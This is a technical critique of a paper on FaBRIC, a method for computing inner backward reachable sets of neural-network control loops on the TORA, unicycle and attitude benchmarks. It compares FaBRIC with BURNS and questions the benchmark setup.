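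The forward test stores its result as a box. This loses no accuracy at the last step if the goal is also a box, because the smallest box around the end states lies in the goal exactly when all the end states do. Boxes do lose accuracy when the program works backwards one step at a time and uses each accepted box as the next target. In TORA, the cart with the rotating actuator, each time step turns the cart's position and velocity by about 6°, and an upright square has to shrink to fit inside a turned one. If we ignore the actuator's small effect, five separate steps would leave a square 62% as wide as the goal. Testing a candidate over all five steps at once would allow a square 72% as wide, but it requires a larger mixed-integer program.

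### Five steps backward on three systems

Akinwande and colleagues computed inner sets for five backward steps on three systems: TORA (four state variables), a unicycle model of a car (four) and an aircraft attitude model (six). For each system they trained three networks, one with half as many neurons as the competition controller, one with the same number and one with double. The table gives the volume of each inner set, with the computing time in brackets.

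| System and network | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴ (33 s) | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ (7 s) | 3.82 × 10⁻⁴ (9 s) | 2.41 × 10⁻⁶ (7 s) |
| TORA, medium | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴ (33 s) | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ (7 s) | 3.82 × 10⁻⁴ (9 s) | 2.40 × 10⁻⁶ (7 s) |
| TORA, large | 4.70 × 10⁻⁴ (66 s) | 7.66 × 10⁻⁵ (11 s) | 3.84 × 10⁻⁴ (14 s) | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ (10 s) |
| Unicycle, small | none (606 s) | 0.0059 (158 s) | 0.0194 (137 s) | 0.0167 (50 s) |
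| Unicycle, medium | none (1,524 s) | 0.0059 (126 s) | 0.0343 (117 s) | 0.0147 (36 s) |
| Unicycle, large | none (1,001 s) | 0.0059 (219 s) | 0.0086 (191 s) | 0.0161 (73 s) |
| Attitude, small | none (558 s) | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ (18,041 s) | 6.86 × 10⁻⁴ (5,297 s) | 4.05 × 10⁻⁴ (13,828 s) |
| Attitude, medium | failed | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ (18,528 s) | 6.68 × 10⁻⁴ (5,724 s) | 4.47 × 10⁻⁴ (14,280 s) |
| Attitude, large | failed | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴ (17,834 s) | 6.83 × 10⁻⁴ (5,401 s) | 4.05 × 10⁻⁴ (13,455 s) |

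Of FaBRIC's three methods, CRISP found the largest set in every case except the large unicycle network, where CLEAN did better. On TORA, CLEAN's boxes were about 160 times smaller than CRISP's, possibly because CLEAN's candidates overshot the true set and had to shrink repeatedly.

A six-dimensional cube with the same volume as CRISP's attitude box has sides of about 0.3, while the goal has sides of 1. Nobody has measured how much of the true backward sets these boxes cover. The outer volumes that Akinwande and colleagues report can't serve as a comparison because they are for the unsafe regions, not the goals.

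Running time depends on more than the number of state variables. CRISP took 9 to 14 seconds on TORA and 117 to 191 seconds on the unicycle, although both have four state variables. TORA's plant has a single nonlinear term, a sine, while the unicycle's multiplies the speed by a sine and a cosine. The attitude equations contain many products of three variables. Network size mattered much less. Going from 32 to 128 neurons per layer changed CRISP's time on attitude by only 2%. Three systems are too few to separate the effect of dimension from that of the plant's equations, but Akinwande and colleagues say their inner methods remain sensitive to the number of dimensions.

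### How fair the comparison with BURNS is

On TORA, BURNS found sets 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's but took about four times as long. Its results for the small and medium networks agree to the hundredth of a second, so one row may be a copy of the other.

Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own version of BURNS from its published description, so a weakness in their program could make the method look worse than it is. They describe the sets BURNS returns as uncertified, whereas FaBRIC's boxes have passed the forward test. But Sidrane and Tumova prove that BURNS is sound. A BURNS ball needs no further test if the solver's bound is valid and the relaxation covers every state the runs can visit. A separate test would still catch programming errors and a badly chosen region.

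On the unicycle, BURNS finished but returned sets with no volume, possibly because of the solver's time limit. Each solver call was limited to 600 seconds, and the run for the small network took 606 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues report only proven bounds, so the reported radius would be zero if the solver ran out of time before proving a positive one.

On attitude, BURNS had trouble finding any states that reach the goal. It samples the whole operating domain, which has a volume of almost 600,000. A random point would land in a region the size of CRISP's box about once in 860 million draws, and memory limited the search to 50 million. The true backward set is at least as large as the box, but apparently still too small to hit reliably. FaBRIC avoids most of this problem by sampling only the outer backward set. BURNS could use the same outer set to choose its centres, which would be an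 obvious improvement and would not change the proof for each ball. BURNS also timed out on attitude with the finer relaxation, so it had to use a coarser one.

RINO had already computed inner approximations of forward reachable sets for nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks when Akinwande and colleagues called BURNS the only existing tool for inner approximations of such systems' reachable sets. Zhang and colleagues had also published a method for backward reachable sets in December 2025, although their control loop has an extra input.

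### Joining forward and backward analysis

FaBRIC divides a run of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the goal. If the forward outer set after F steps lies inside the backward inner set, every initial state reaches the goal, because the state is in the backward inner set after F steps and in the goal B steps later.

To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe region, the program checks that no forward outer set touches the region. It also checks that the last forward outer set does not touch any of the region's backward outer sets for up to B steps.

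Akinwande and colleagues used 15 forward and 5 backward steps on TORA, 47 and 3 on the unicycle, and 8 and 2 on attitude. They kept the backward part short because a backward step takes more computation than a forward step. The table compares the running times, in seconds, of FaBRIC and forward analysis alone. One forward run checks both properties, but FaBRIC needs one backward analysis for the goal and another for the unsafe region, so the last column adds the times for the two.

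| System and network | Forward only | FaBRIC, reaching the goal | FaBRIC, avoiding the unsafe region | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
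| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the unicycle, FaBRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast as forward analysis when checking either the goal or the unsafe region, but only 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast when checking both. On TORA, it was about eight times slower for both. On attitude, it was up to 1.75 times as fast for the unsafe region but slower for the goal, and it took about twice as long for both. The figures for both properties add the times of the two checks, which counts the forward steps twice. A program could run those steps once and share the result, which would improve the unicycle figures. On attitude, FaBRIC would still be slower than forward analysis for both properties, because checking the goal alone already takes longer.

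The inner set may not be responsible for the faster proofs of reaching the goal. Suppose the forward outer set after 47 steps lies in a box that has passed the forward test. The forward set is smaller than the box, so it would normally pass the same test, and the program could test it directly without searching for a box. A forward analysis restarted at step 47 would therefore be a natural comparison. Like the balls in BURNS, the inner set is more useful for checking the same goal for many initial sets. Backward outer sets are different, as the example of the vehicle that passes an obstacle on either side showed.

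The TORA benchmark is a poor test of the networks, because the plant alone determines whether the cart reaches the goal and whether it avoids the unsafe region. The cart starts with a position between 0.6 and 0.7 and a velocity between −0.7 and −0.6. The goal requires a position of at least 0.5 and a velocity of at least −0.5. While the position is above 0.5, the velocity keeps falling, so it stays too low for the goal. The velocity also stays negative for all 20 steps whatever the actuator does, so the position never rises again. With the sets as printed, no network can bring the cart to the goal, and the TORA times for reaching it can't come from successful proofs. The cart also can't enter the unsafe region around the origin, because the actuator is too weak to bring it there in 20 steps.

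In the printed unicycle data, the operating domain allows speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at about 1.5. This may be a misprint. If the program used that domain, its backward outer set could leave out faster states that lead to the unsafe region, which would invalidate the safety proof.
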